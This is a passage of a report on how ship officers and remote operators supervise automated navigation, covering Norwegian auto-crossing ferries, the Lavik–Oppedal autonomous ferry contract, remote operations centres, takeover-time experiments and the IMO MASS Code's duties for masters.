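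van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, define transparency as disclosing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. For the worked encounter, one line on the display would be enough: target tracked, CPA 0.55 nm, limit 0.50 nm, no turn planned. A master who read it could change the limit or take over without knowing how the software calculates anything. In this case, a clear display does replace technical knowledge.

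It cannot do so when the data are wrong. If the target is making 12 knots and the software has it at 10, the display will still show a CPA of 0.55 nm and a sensible reason for holding course. An explanation based on the same bad track would only make the mistake more convincing. The master can catch the error by taking repeated bearings of the target from the bridge. The bearing would change by about 4° in the first ten minutes if the target were making 10 knots, but at 12 knots it would stay steady, as it does on any collision course.

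The master also has to know what the software leaves out. An explanation drawn from a cost function will not cover a rule, a radio call or a fishing net that the function does not include. Officers can learn about these omissions in type-specific training. A technical background might help them ask better questions, such as whether the software keeps a record of an earlier encounter or what happens when a target is close to a limit.

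But technical skill helps little if the manufacturer keeps the method secret. Wärtsilä, for commercial reasons, did not disclose AIM's algorithm to Weber and colleagues. When AIM turned a ship to port against the regulations, they could only report that it did so "for unknown reasons", possibly because of the planned route. They were specialists with a simulator and time to repeat the test, so an engineer on the bridge would be unlikely to explain the turn any better.

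Machine-learning software may be even harder to explain than software that uses a cost function, which has separate penalties that a display can name. A neural network's decision comes from many interconnected values that have no obvious meaning for a navigator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies, warns that this opacity makes it hard for both remote operators and seafarers on nearby ships to predict what such a system will do.

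## Automated car ferries in Norway

Captains on several Norwegian car ferries already work every day with automation that follows a route and can dock the ship. Unlike the collision-avoidance software in the simulator trials, these systems do not account for other vessels. Most of the evidence about these crews comes from Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and his colleagues. They met captains who trust their automation and sometimes use it in ways its makers did not intend. Norwegian officers generally doubt that more autonomous ships will make the sea safer, but the state has ordered a ferry service that will need as little human intervention as possible.

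### What the system does and what the captain does

Unlike an ordinary autopilot, auto-crossing controls the ferry's speed as well as its course, so the ferry follows a fixed route and reaches each waypoint at a set time. Aalberg explains in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* that the system gives no collision warnings and makes no evasive manoeuvres. The captain therefore has to keep a full lookout and take over when the ferry must give way.

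Near the quay, an alarm prompts the captain to take manual control or, if the ferry has it, start auto-docking. If nobody responds, for instance because the captain has suddenly fallen ill, more alarms follow, and eventually the ferry stops at a set point and stays there. This is a fallback state, a predefined condition that a ship enters when it cannot safely carry on as normal. During docking, an officer on the bridge starts a vacuum system that holds the ferry to the quay.

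Aalberg, Wahl and Lamvik spent nine days on six of these ferries for *Adopt or adapt?* (2023). The ferries served three crossings run by two companies. The researchers watched crews at work and interviewed 33 people, including 19 bridge officers.

### Using the emergency stop in fog

The written procedure requires the navigator to take over at any auto-crossing alarm, but one captain preferred to wait for the third or fourth. After taking over at the first alarm, the captain had to remember to accelerate a little, or the controls would change from transit mode to manoeuvring mode. Waiting allowed the captain to glide into the dock and save energy. The captain believed that everyone on the crossing did the same.

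Investigators found that many officers silenced electronic chart alarms they did not understand, but the ferry captain knew what the alarm meant and what would happen next. Aalberg and colleagues still think the captain's habit probably reduces safety margins, mainly because the ferry arrives faster.

Crews also found that they could use the fallback stop to hold position. These ferries have no dynamic positioning, a system that keeps a ship in one place automatically, so a captain waiting for an occupied berth normally has to make constant small corrections. On a calm evening with few passengers, some officers ignored every alarm to see what would happen, and the ferry held itself still. Crews then used the fallback stop in queues and fog, which left them free to watch the water. Neither the manufacturer nor the shipping company had suggested this use.

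Using the emergency stop is a clever solution, and it probably makes waiting in fog easier. But the captain cannot know everything the stop does to connected systems, and Aalberg and colleagues leave open how using it affects safety overall. Only the manufacturer could reliably say what the stop changes, so crews need a quick way to ask.

Another episode shows how a crew can divide technical work. At one quay the charging port would not open, and the captain called the chief engineer to find the fault. The captain then decided that there was no time to charge and that the ferry would make the next crossing on its backup diesel engines. To decide this, the captain had to know what the diesels could do, but not why the port had jammed. On a ship without an engineer, the captain would have had to find the fault as well as decide how to make the crossing.

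### Training on the bridge

A navigator new to one of these ferries generally needs 20 to 30 hours of familiarisation before the captain approves them to sail it alone. The crew largely decides what the familiarisation covers. One captain described putting newcomers in the chair to see how quickly they learned. Only one of the three crossings required a formal course on auto-crossing and auto-docking. The other two offered a voluntary course, which few officers seem to have attended.

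One captain complained that the company paid too little attention to "system understanding". Officers who were present while the supplier developed and tested the equipment learned a lot, but the rest had to learn from colleagues. This supports the organisational explanation, because the knowledge existed but the companies spread it unevenly. It also gives some support to the technical explanation, if "technical" means knowing this particular system. Nobody compared captains with and without technical backgrounds.

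Informal teaching by phone spread useful tricks faster than a revised manual could, but it spread bad habits just as fast. Navigators on sister ships called each other to compare methods, including which of two buttons was better for starting the charger.

### Trust and button-pressing

*Does it do the same as we would?* (Aalberg, Holen and colleagues, 2024) reports that crews were sceptical of the automation at first but came to trust it, and sometimes to rely on it too much, as they used it. They judged it by whether it sailed as a good seafarer would. Swedish navigators similarly judged Wärtsilä's collision-avoidance advice by comparing it with their own plans.

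As in that trial, agreement on ordinary trips shows little about how the system will behave when something goes wrong.

Captains also knew local traffic customs that the software did not account for. On one crossing, the collision regulations sometimes gave the ferry the right to hold its course while a cruise ship gave way. In practice, the cruise ship's crew expected the ferry to wait, since a ferry can turn more easily. Captains told Aalberg that following the rules blindly could put them in danger. With auto-crossing, the captain can take over and wait, but a ferry that avoids collisions by itself would need software that accounts for the custom.

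For *From captain to button-presser*, Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022) interviewed five operators on ferries that had recently received automated navigation. The operators felt they were becoming a backup for the machine, pressing a button to start it and stepping in when something went wrong. The researchers link this change to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and strained working relationships.

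Aalberg's informants complained about some of the same things, but mostly saw automation as a tool. One navigator liked that two people were free to keep lookout while the ferry kept to its route. The difference may come from how long crews had used the equipment or how freely they could switch it off, though five interviews are too few to tell. They show that some experienced operators dislike the new role, but not how common the feeling is.

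### How handling skills fade

Docking by hand depends on timing. The captain has to judge how far the ferry will continue after the thrust drops, how much the wind will push it sideways and how soon a correction will take effect. Captains learn this by making a correction, seeing what happens and adjusting the next one. They don't get this practice when they watch the system dock the ferry.

Ferry captains normally get a lot of practice at docking. If a crossing takes 20 minutes and the ferry spends ten minutes at each quay, it docks every half hour, or 16 times in an eight-hour shift. When auto-docking handles all but one of these, manual practice falls by 94%. The captain may also choose a calm moment for the remaining one, and so get out of practice at docking in a gale. Yet the captain may have to take over in a gale because of a fault, perhaps with a thruster out of action.

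Newer captains may never have learned to dock the ferry manually. One of Aalberg's informants warned that officers who had always let the system dock would lack a feel for the ferry when a failure forced them to take control.

The crews had partly dealt with this themselves. On at least one ferry, newcomers had to master autopilot, auto-crossing and manual sailing. The company had not set this requirement. "We have decided it here on board," the captain said. Aalberg and colleagues consider it a safety improvement, and it cost the company nothing. But it applies to newcomers, so it does not help a captain who has let the system dock for three years. Captains on ferries without auto-docking still practise docking at the end of every trip. Some also sail by hand because they enjoy it, and one called it among "the most joyful things I do".

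Neither research team measured skill loss. It is plausible that captains' skills decay on these ferries, but nobody knows how fast, or whether one manual docking a shift is enough to prevent it. A fairly simple test would be to have captains dock manually in a simulator before their ferry receives auto-docking and again a year later, comparing them with captains whose ferries had not changed.

### How many officers answered the survey

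The fieldwork covered a small group of ferry crews, so Aalberg also used a 2023 survey of seafarers on Norwegian ships, which the consultancy Safetec ran for the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* gives the number of bridge officers surveyed as more than 8,000, but its figures for captains and navigators add up to 2,016 (1,789 Norwegian and 227 international). The Authority's own summary, *Spørreundersøkelsen maritim sikkerhet*, shows that the larger number is the total for seafarers of all kinds, including fishing crews.

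| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Seafarers who took part | About 8,400 |
| Those who answered questions on future automation | Nearly 7,000 |
| Bridge officers | 2,016 |
| Bridge officers who also wrote comments on the safety of automation | 1,009 |

*Spørreundersøkelsen maritim sikkerhet* (Flatebø and Sørskår, 2023) describes a maritime safety survey in which Safetec emailed 34,000 people and interviewed another 1,000 by telephone. At most a quarter of those approached took part, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The response rate was higher on domestic ferries, where about half the workforce answered.

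### Pride and doubts about autonomy

Bridge officers rated their trust in the automated systems they already used at an average of 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seafarers as a whole rated "increased autonomy" at only 2.19, and those on domestic ferries were among the most sceptical.

The gap is large, but the two scores measure different things. The first comes from questions about whether existing systems were reliable, and the second from questions about whether autonomous vessels and more automation would make seafaring safer. A captain could think an autonomous ferry perfectly reliable and still not expect it to be safer than a ferry with a good crew. Another reason for the gap, according to Aalberg, is that officers trust an autopilot because they can turn it off whenever they like.

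In *Pride and mistrust?* (2024), Aalberg tested whether officers' commitment to their profession was related to their trust in autonomy. The regression controlled for age, experience, ship type, trust in existing automation and several other factors. Each extra point of commitment was associated with a trust score about 21% lower. For example, if an officer with a commitment of 4 scored 2.4 on trust, a similar officer with a commitment of 5 would score about 1.9.

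The relationship was strongest among younger officers. Aalberg suggests that they may feel they have more of a career to lose. But the survey had no questions about job security, and the ferry crews he interviewed did not seem worried about it.

Pride explains only a small part of the differences in officers' trust. The average commitment score was 4.67, so few officers' scores differ by a whole point, and the model left most of the variation in trust unexplained. The survey also cannot show whether proud officers resist a useful technology or know more about what could go wrong with it.

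### Twelve concerns

Half of the bridge officers also wrote comments. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, a professor at NTNU, sorted the 1,009 responses with a structural topic model, a statistical method for finding themes in large amounts of text. The model groups words that tend to occur in the same responses, so "fire", "evacuate" and "passengers" may form one topic if they often appear together. It treats each response as a mixture of topics, and can take account of facts about the writer, such as age. Researchers choose the number of topics and name them after reading typical responses, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

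They identified 12 topics. The comments below paraphrase examples from Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*.

| Topic | What officers wrote |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability and human control | Automation can fail, so people must supervise it |
| Important tasks on board | Who will do the maintenance and evacuate passengers? |
| Reliability of the technology | It has to be almost flawless |
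| Manual override | Today's sensors are too unreliable to leave alone |
| Human presence | Software cannot replace people when something unforeseen happens |
| Competence and awareness | Crews will know less about navigation and wait for alarms |
| Emergencies | Crews are already too small for a crisis |
| Backup systems | Several systems should do the same job and check each other |
| Crew size | Companies should not use automation as an excuse to cut safety crew |
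| Usable systems and training | Equipment should be easy to repair and to operate by hand |
| Gradual introduction | Trials should last a long time, with people on board |
| Weather and traffic | An autonomous ship may not take the bad-weather route |

Several of the 12 topics overlap, but the list is much more specific than a general dislike of technology would produce. Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about their own skills, fearing that they would become mentally lazy and depend too much on the system.

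Most of the comments are predictions about ships that barely exist yet. Researchers doing fieldwork on the ferries found some overreliance, which supports the concern about dependence. These studies contain no comparable evidence on how autonomous ships cope with a power failure or four-metre waves.

The concern about crew size is better supported. In the 2023 survey, 71% of 1,115 domestic ferry workers disagreed that their crew was large enough for safety. About two-thirds said their duties effectively required them to be in several places at once, and a similar share said this of their emergency duties. These are still opinions, but they describe the respondents' current jobs. Automation that frees a captain from steering could ease the problem, but not if the company responds by removing a deckhand who would help with an evacuation.

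### The Lavik–Oppedal contract

The next step in automation is a ferry route across the Sognefjord, north of Bergen. The route carried 1.2 million cars in 2022. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which buys the service, chose the ferry company Fjord1 because it offered the best combination of price and quality, according to Shippax's *Fjord1 signed contract for the world's first ferry connection with autonomous ferries*. The contract lists 23 functions to automate. It also requires a control centre on land, according to Ferry Shipping News (2024).

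Fjord1 had to design much of the automation before it won the contract. In an announcement by HAV Group (2024), Fjord1's chief technical officer, Nils Kristian Berge, credited a HAV Group subsidiary with helping to develop the automation concept that led to the award. The subsidiary's system will steer, cross the fjord and dock "without the need for human intervention". Fjord1 may have consulted its own captains before the award, but any officer who joins the crossing later will work under a contract that already sets the main division of work between captain and software.

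Aalberg criticises the Roads Administration's demand for minimal human intervention, and suggests that giving seafarers' expertise less weight may explain some of their scepticism. In his fieldwork, ferry captains accepted automation as a tool they could switch off, and they kept their skills by sailing manually. A contract that aims to minimise human intervention discourages captains from switching off the automation and from practising manual sailing. The buyer could instead require regular manual docking and long trials with crews, and pay for the time they take.

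Automated service had not begun when Fjord1 took over the crossing on 1 September 2026. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reports that the shipyard was late delivering the four new ferries, so Fjord1 planned to start with two of its own older ships and two from the previous operator. Fjord1 expected the new ferries that autumn and intended to test each one before putting it into service. Auto-crossing and auto-docking are due in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028 (Shippax, 2025). It is unclear whether the late delivery will push these dates back.

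It is not yet clear how large the future crew will be or what training it will receive. Fjord1 plans to automate boarding and have staff monitor the ferries from a centre in Florø, according to Ferry Shipping News' *The Construction of the Autonomous Fjord1 Ferries Has Started* (2024). But the Norwegian Maritime Authority regulates minimum crews, so automating 23 functions does not by itself entitle Fjord1 to sail with fewer people. According to the research institute Fafo, a company that wants an exemption must apply in writing, give special reasons and show that the arrangement is safe.

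### The shortage of seafarers

Fjord1 presented the contract as a way to take the green ferry industry a step further (Workboat365). The ferry company Torghatten has ordered a system that includes auto-crossing, auto-docking and collision avoidance for a self-driving service between Flakk and Rørvik, near Trondheim. The system's supplier, Kongsberg Maritime, argues that self-driving ferries can help increase safety.

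Recruitment is the most pressing reason to automate Norway's car ferries. Norway has trouble finding enough seafarers, and advocates present autonomous ships as part of the answer. In September 2026, Torghatten admitted that staffing difficulties had caused cancellations and delays between Halhjem and Sandvikvåg, south of Bergen (Svenningsen, 2026, *Slik forklarer sjefen problema*).

Automation will not relieve the shortage much while each ferry needs the same minimum crew. Aalberg warns that it could even make recruitment harder if most seafarers distrust the ships they would be joining. Losing the younger officers who are most committed to the profession is a particular worry, since the industry needs them to stay long enough to become captains.

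## Supervising ships from a remote operations centre

A captain who dislikes what a ferry's automation is doing can switch it off and look out of the window. An operator in a remote operations centre sees the ship only through cameras, instruments and a data link, and may have other ships to watch. Norwegian companies still want to move bridge crews ashore, because one crew could then look after several ships. Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (2026) cites an industry forecast of a worldwide shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026.

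Experiments at the Norwegian university NTNU suggest that time, workload and decision support affect a remote operator more than a background in navigation does. But the experiments did not compare operators with and without technical training.

### Who works in the centre and who is still on board

Yara Birkeland is an 80 m electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, a trip of about an hour. According to its owner, Yara, it made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Sensors and computers take the ship to its destination, and robot arms moor it. The crew had fallen from five to three by 2024. Kongsberg, which supplies the ship's technology, expected the crew to fall to two when the technician moved to a centre in Horten, but the law still required people on the bridge.

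The company Massterly runs the centre. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, Massterly received approval in July 2025 to operate one vessel from shore and in October for two per operator, then began a trial with three in February 2026. The other two vessels are Marit and Therese, electric barges that belong to the grocery company ASKO.

Kenneth Vestly, the operator on the first three-ship shift, was a technician. The project moves the chief engineer's job ashore, and Kongsberg lists power management, ballast water and deck machinery among the systems the engineer can monitor and control from a desk. The screens show alarms, camera feeds and drawings of each ship's layout. Vestly said the job felt almost like standing on the bridge, but that it worked because of the dialogue with the crews on board.

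All three ships still had bridge teams when that trial began. Krogness reports that in July 2026, while Marit was awaiting final approval, it had two people aboard who could take control if necessary. Some smaller vessels already sail with no one on board, such as Reach Remote 1, a remotely operated 24 m vessel for mapping and inspecting the seabed.

The Massterly trial is weak evidence about how a master would cope alone ashore, because it moved the chief engineer, the officer whose work changes least. Chief engineers already spend much of the day monitoring automation. But the trial also suggests a way to staff a centre, with an engineer watching the machinery of several ships while navigators handle the traffic, so that neither has to learn the other's profession.

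### What a master can no longer feel or hear

Lynch (2025) points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, so they depend more on technology. The master of CFL Performer asked about the depth because the ship's vibration had changed, and nobody on the bridge acted on any other warning. An experienced officer can recognise a loss of stability from a slow, lazy roll, and the thud of the bow into waves is a reason to slow down. Officers also feel the anchor chain by hand to check whether the anchor is dragging. The collision regulations require a lookout by hearing as well as sight, partly because the crew may hear another ship's fog signal before they can see the ship.

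Smell gives early warning of an overheated bearing or an electrical fire, sometimes before a detector reacts. On an uncrewed ship, nobody can go below to find its source.

Designers can replace some of these cues. A microphone can carry a fog signal ashore, and a motion sensor can measure rolling more precisely than a person. But someone has to decide in advance which cues to send. On CFL Performer, any unfamiliar change was enough to prompt a question from the master, without a vibration alarm set to a threshold.

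Cadets and navigators in workshops at the University of Plymouth also worried that remote control would feel like a game, and that operators might feel too safe and too detached from their mistakes. The workshops collected opinions about detachment but did not measure it. Working ashore does have benefits, since operators don't get seasick and can go home to sleep.

### Cameras and data links

An operator watching a camera feed sees less detail than a person looking out of a bridge window. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90° view has about 21 pixels per degree. A 10 m boat one nautical mile away spans about 0.3°, so it is fewer than seven pixels wide on the screen. A person on the bridge can make out detail nearly three times finer. Zooming in would help, but the operator would see less of the surrounding water.

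The data link adds a delay. At 8 knots a ship moves about 4 m in one second, which hardly matters in a wide fjord. Near a quay, an operator who sees the effect of a correction a second late may already have made another, causing the ship to swing too far.

Interruptions are probably a bigger problem than delay. Bokern (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, tested remote control over mobile networks in a harbour and found that it generally met the relevant guidelines. But signals weakened near cranes and dry docks, and one provider's 4G network lost a lot of data, while another's 5G network stayed stable. Running two control stations at once made the connection less reliable. If the video freezes, the operator may mistake an old picture of clear water for a current one unless the display marks it as old. Operators need to know what the ship will do when the link fails, but not how a mobile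 network works.

### The takeover experiments at NTNU

The most direct evidence on the takeover itself comes from NTNU's Shore Control Lab in Trondheim. Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), describes the lab as a full-scale prototype of a remote operations centre for autonomous ships.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulation. Each participant intervened twice, once when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and once when the participant had to detect the event and take over without being asked. The researchers varied five conditions.

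| Condition | Alternatives | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group excelled over the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, though it affected boredom |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |

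The researchers concluded that both groups had skills that carried over to the job. But the study had only 32 participants, the same as the number of possible combinations of five conditions with two alternatives each (2⁵). If each person had a different combination, every row of the table would compare 16 people with 16 others. A comparison of that size can detect a large effect, such as cutting the time by two-thirds, but could easily miss a moderate advantage for navigators.

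It would also leave only one person for each exact combination, so claims about how the conditions interact need caution. In a preprint with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that background mattered in combination with multitasking and decision support, and that it favoured gamers. The published paper's abstract omits this result. Recruiting gamers on the strength of the preprint would be unwise, as would concluding from the published paper that sea experience is useless.

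Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used a simulation of NTNU's autonomous research ferry milliAmpere2 to estimate how likely operators were to make errors when taking over to avoid a collision. They combined the results in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how the probability of an error changes with the conditions. Available time had the largest effect, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had a warning beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only when time was also short, and experience had no significant effect. The two papers share several authors and nearly the same list of conditions, so they may not be independent evidence.

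Cheng and colleagues also explain why the two kinds of intervention differ. The automation can alert the operator when it detects a situation it cannot handle, but if it fails without detecting the failure, the operator has to find the problem by watching. A faster or clearer alarm therefore helps only when the automation detects the problem.

### Where experience did help

Experience made a large difference in the Plymouth simulator exercises. To imitate an attack on the signal, the researchers moved a ship's satellite position 300 m east every two minutes while teams took the ship through fog off Land's End. Cadets and navigators with moderate experience took eight minutes on average to notice, and by then the displayed position was 1.2 km wrong. Senior navigators noticed almost at once and needed 15 seconds to check the error and report it. They then fixed the ship's position by radar,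 which did not depend on the false signal.

The simulator had the bridge controls of a conventional ship, and each team had five or six people, far more than a remote centre would assign to one ship. The study also included only a small group of experienced navigators. They admitted that they would have missed a slower drift, or one in which an attacker had altered the radar picture to match.

In another exercise, the rudder jammed hard to port and the engine went to full ahead as the ship entered Valencia. The ship would hit the pier in 2 minutes 40 seconds whatever the team did. Every team noticed within seconds, but they hesitated for an average of 40 seconds, a quarter of the time they had, before starting an emergency response.

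The time available helps explain why the NTNU and Plymouth results seem to conflict. Someone with 20 seconds to avoid a collision has no time to compare instruments, so experience in comparing them is of little use. The senior navigators at Plymouth had both the time and a second source of position. Some of the less experienced participants suspected an error but did not know how to check it, which training in navigation could teach them.

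An operator who notices a problem must still decide whether to intervene. In a Norwegian simulator experiment, seven deck officers each supervised an autonomous ship through eight traffic situations, with one or two minutes to judge the manoeuvre it proposed. A panel of experts considered intervention necessary in half of the 56 runs. The officers also intervened in exactly half, but not always in the runs where the panel considered it necessary. One officer took over in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were not clearly more accurate, although seven people are too few to rule out a link.

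### Working out a takeover budget

Whether an operator can help depends on simple arithmetic:

spare time = time to danger − time before the alert − time to understand the scene − ship's response time

The time needed to understand the situation is the hardest to estimate. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting around 20 seconds or more for a person already in the control room. The researchers also surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, and treated the ship as a system that had been running without the master. On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand what was happening. Their answers had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007).

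In their most stressful calls, the masters reported needing 3.1 minutes on average and having 8.1 minutes available. That left five minutes for them to decide on a manoeuvre and for the ship to respond. Some responses were slower, and the longest emergency time was ten minutes. These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a console does not have to make.

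Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is moving down a fjord at 8 knots when a ferry leaves a quay and crosses its path. They will collide in six minutes if neither changes course or speed. The software tracks the ferry and searches for a safe manoeuvre for 90 seconds, finds none, and alerts the centre. The operator needs two minutes to understand the situation, and the ship then needs 90 seconds to turn or slow enough to pass clear. These times are invented but fall within the range found in the studies.

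| Seconds | Operator is free | Operator is docking another ship |
|---|---|---|
| Time to danger | 360 | 360 |
| Before the alert | −90 | −90 |
| Making the other ship safe | 0 | −90 |
| Understanding the scene | −120 | −120 |
| Ship's response | −90 | −90 |
| Spare time | 60 | −30 |

A free operator has one minute to spare, in which the ship travels about 250 m. An equally skilled operator with the same display who first has to stop docking another ship is 30 seconds too late. In practice the operator could be even later, because the second ship may face a different wind, turn more slowly or be in another mode.

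An alert one minute earlier would leave the busy operator with 30 seconds to spare, and so would a display that halved the time needed to understand the scene. Teaching the operator how the software tracks ships would save time only if it helped them understand the scene faster, which it might if the alert was about a faulty sensor but probably wouldn't if the ferry was in plain view. If the software never raises an alert, the operator must notice the ferry unaided, and a delay of eight minutes, like that of the cadets at Plymouth, would use up all the available time.

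### How often two ships need help at once

Krogness describes Kongsberg's plan for this problem. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information from each ship. When a ship needs help, the screens change to give a full view of it. If several ships have trouble at the same time, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of them.

Such a transfer could be rare or routine, depending on the number of ships. Suppose each ship needs help once every five hours, at random, and each case occupies the operator for ten minutes. If n is the number of ships, r the rate of alerts per ship and t the time each one takes, the probability that another ship calls during that time is:

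1 − e^(−(n − 1)rt)

Here rt is 0.2 × 1/6, or 1/30. The probability is about 6% with three ships and 26% with ten. Since more ships also produce more alerts, overlaps rise from about one a day to 12 a day. A centre with three ships might manage by calling a colleague from the next room, but one with ten would need a second operator ready almost all the time.

In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants played a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries, and took control of one real research ferry during a sea trial. The trial helped develop the interface but was too small to establish how many ships one person can supervise.

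Random alerts are also easier to handle than alerts with a shared cause. A storm or a network failure would affect many ships at once, so the other crews would be busy too.

### Safety by Design

*Safety by Design*, a June 2026 book by researchers connected with NTNU and its partners, argues that developers should plan for the operator from the beginning. The Maritime Executive's *Book Review* identifies meaningful human control as the book's central concept. People have such control if they keep their situational awareness, the authority to decide and the ability to intervene. Ole Andreas Alsos, one of the book's editors, who also worked on the takeover experiments, says safety "must be designed into the relationship between people, organizations and technology".

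In the fjord example, the operator who is docking another ship has full authority over both ships and may fully understand the danger once the right screen appears. But with 30 seconds too few to prevent the collision, the operator does not have meaningful control, and being named as responsible would not change that. After trials with maritime practitioners, a University of York project similarly warned that people could unfairly blame remote operators for failures the operators had no meaningful way to influence.

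Approval could include the same calculation. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk-assessment method from the European Maritime Safety Agency that identifies when a centre must intervene and what information it needs. The method also accounts for the operator's response time and workload in judging how effective the intervention would be. If an approval body applied this strictly, a company that wanted one person to supervise ten ships would have to show that the person could still act in time when two of them needed help at once.

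Lynch's thesis uses a related method to predict operator errors before the centre is built. It divides an uncrewed survey mission into small tasks and identifies how the design could lead an operator to make a mistake in each. This would help designers correct some flaws early, but it does not measure how often operators would make those mistakes.

### Can a better control room replace technical training?

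The case for better design is fairly strong when supervisors have too little time. In the NTNU experiments, decision support, longer warning and fewer ships all improved performance, and a company can provide all three without teaching anyone engineering. Wróbel and colleagues also found that alarms could be much better. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters thought the watch officer's handover was effective, but only 18 thought the bridge alarms were. A good officer explains which ship is the problem and what they have already tried, whereas many alarms only show which limit the ship has crossed.

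Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* reports that NTNU also tested a new remote workstation on milliAmpere1, an earlier research ferry. Alsos argues there that situational awareness "cannot be added at the end". This is probably right, because an operator cannot see a view that no camera was fitted to capture. But even if the workstation is good for driving one small ferry, its operator might not recognise a fault in the software.

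Wrong information is harder to design for, because an operator ashore cannot check the display by taking a bearing from the bridge. A designer could add an automatic comparison of radar and satellite positions, which would have revealed the Plymouth drift within minutes. For faults that no automatic comparison covers, the operator still has to know which displays share a source.

The available experiments cannot show how much technical knowledge of this kind an operator needs. Comparing navigators with gamers reveals little about the effect of technical training, because gamers are used to screens but are not engineers. An earlier European project tested a shore control centre with four master mariners and only one ship's engineer, which is too few for a comparison. A fair test of navigators against engineers would also need some runs in which the decision support was wrong. If the engineers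 rejected the bad advice more often, that would show that better design had not made up for the navigators' weaker technical knowledge.

Massterly's centre avoids part of the problem by having a technician supervise the ships. Once the navigators also come ashore, a master who sees a strange position on the screen could ask the engineer at the next desk. This would work only if every shift had an engineer who knew the navigation software in addition to the pumps and batteries, and who was not busy with another ship.

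## What the international code for autonomous ships requires of the master

The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), requires each ship to have one master who is responsible for it, however many engineers work in a remote operations centre. Under the Code, the master should be able to understand what the software reports, check its decisions and override it. Designers should make this possible, and masters should have more training than a conventional certificate requires. But the Code does not specify what that extra training should contain.

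The Code applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover Norway's automated car ferries. It is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" instead of "must". Ships that follow it must still comply with SOLAS and the collision regulations.

### Operational envelope, design domain and fallback state

An autonomous ship has limits at two levels. The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system, such as a camera, works as intended. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including the area, weather and traffic it can operate in and how people and software divide the work. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose in advance.

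Suppose fog comes in around an uncrewed coastal ship that uses cameras and radar to find small boats. The cameras need visibility of at least 2 nautical miles (nm). Below that, the envelope allows the ship to continue on radar alone, at reduced speed, as long as visibility is at least 1 nm.

| Situation | What the ship does | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility 5 nm | Sails as planned | Normal operation |
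| Visibility 1.5 nm, so the cameras are outside their design domain | Slows down and relies on radar | Degraded state |
| Visibility 0.5 nm, so the ship is outside its envelope | Stops in open water and alerts the centre | Fallback state |
| The stopped ship drifts towards a shoal | Drops anchor on the operator's command, while the centre calls a tug | Contingency plan |

Each system should detect whether it is within its design domain. An alert should sound when a critical system is about to leave its domain, and another when the ship enters a fallback state. A ship that leaves its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an "unsafe state".

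The master has to know that losing the cameras at 1.5 nm is no reason to stop this ship. That should be easy to look up, because the record attached to the safety certificate lists the ship's limits, the conditions for entering each fallback state and what the ship will do in that state.

These arrangements work best for limits that a sensor can measure, such as visibility. On a clear day, the cameras may mistake a fishing boat for a buoy. Because conditions are well within the cameras' design domain, no alert sounds and the ship does not enter a fallback state, so someone has to notice the mistake.

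Crews may also find other uses for a fallback state, as Norwegian ferry captains did when they used the emergency stop to wait in fog. On a ship that follows the Code, the concept of operations would have to allow this. This document describes how the ship works, and the flag state bases its approval on it. Changing it would give the manufacturer a chance to check for side effects, though crews might find the process too slow to bother with.

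### The duties to understand, verify and override

IMO gives the master and remote operators three duties, and gives software developers a matching task for each.

| Duty | What the person should be able to do | What the software should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Interpret what the system reports | Accurate, timely and unambiguous information |
| Supervise and verify | Check the system's decisions, "as appropriate" | Timely indicators of the status of each task |
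| Override | Intervene or take over when necessary | A way to take over quickly enough to limit the risk |

Under the Code, crew and operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could promise this, given that only 18 of the 60 navigators in Chan's experiment noticed that their ship was turning off course. The provision makes more sense as an instruction to the people who divide the work, since it follows a sentence about how to allocate functions. They should not give the software a task that its supervisor could not safely take back.

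Verification is the weakest of the three duties. A status indicator shows what the software is doing, but not whether its data are correct. The Royal Majesty's officers could see that the autopilot was following the route, but it was using a false position.

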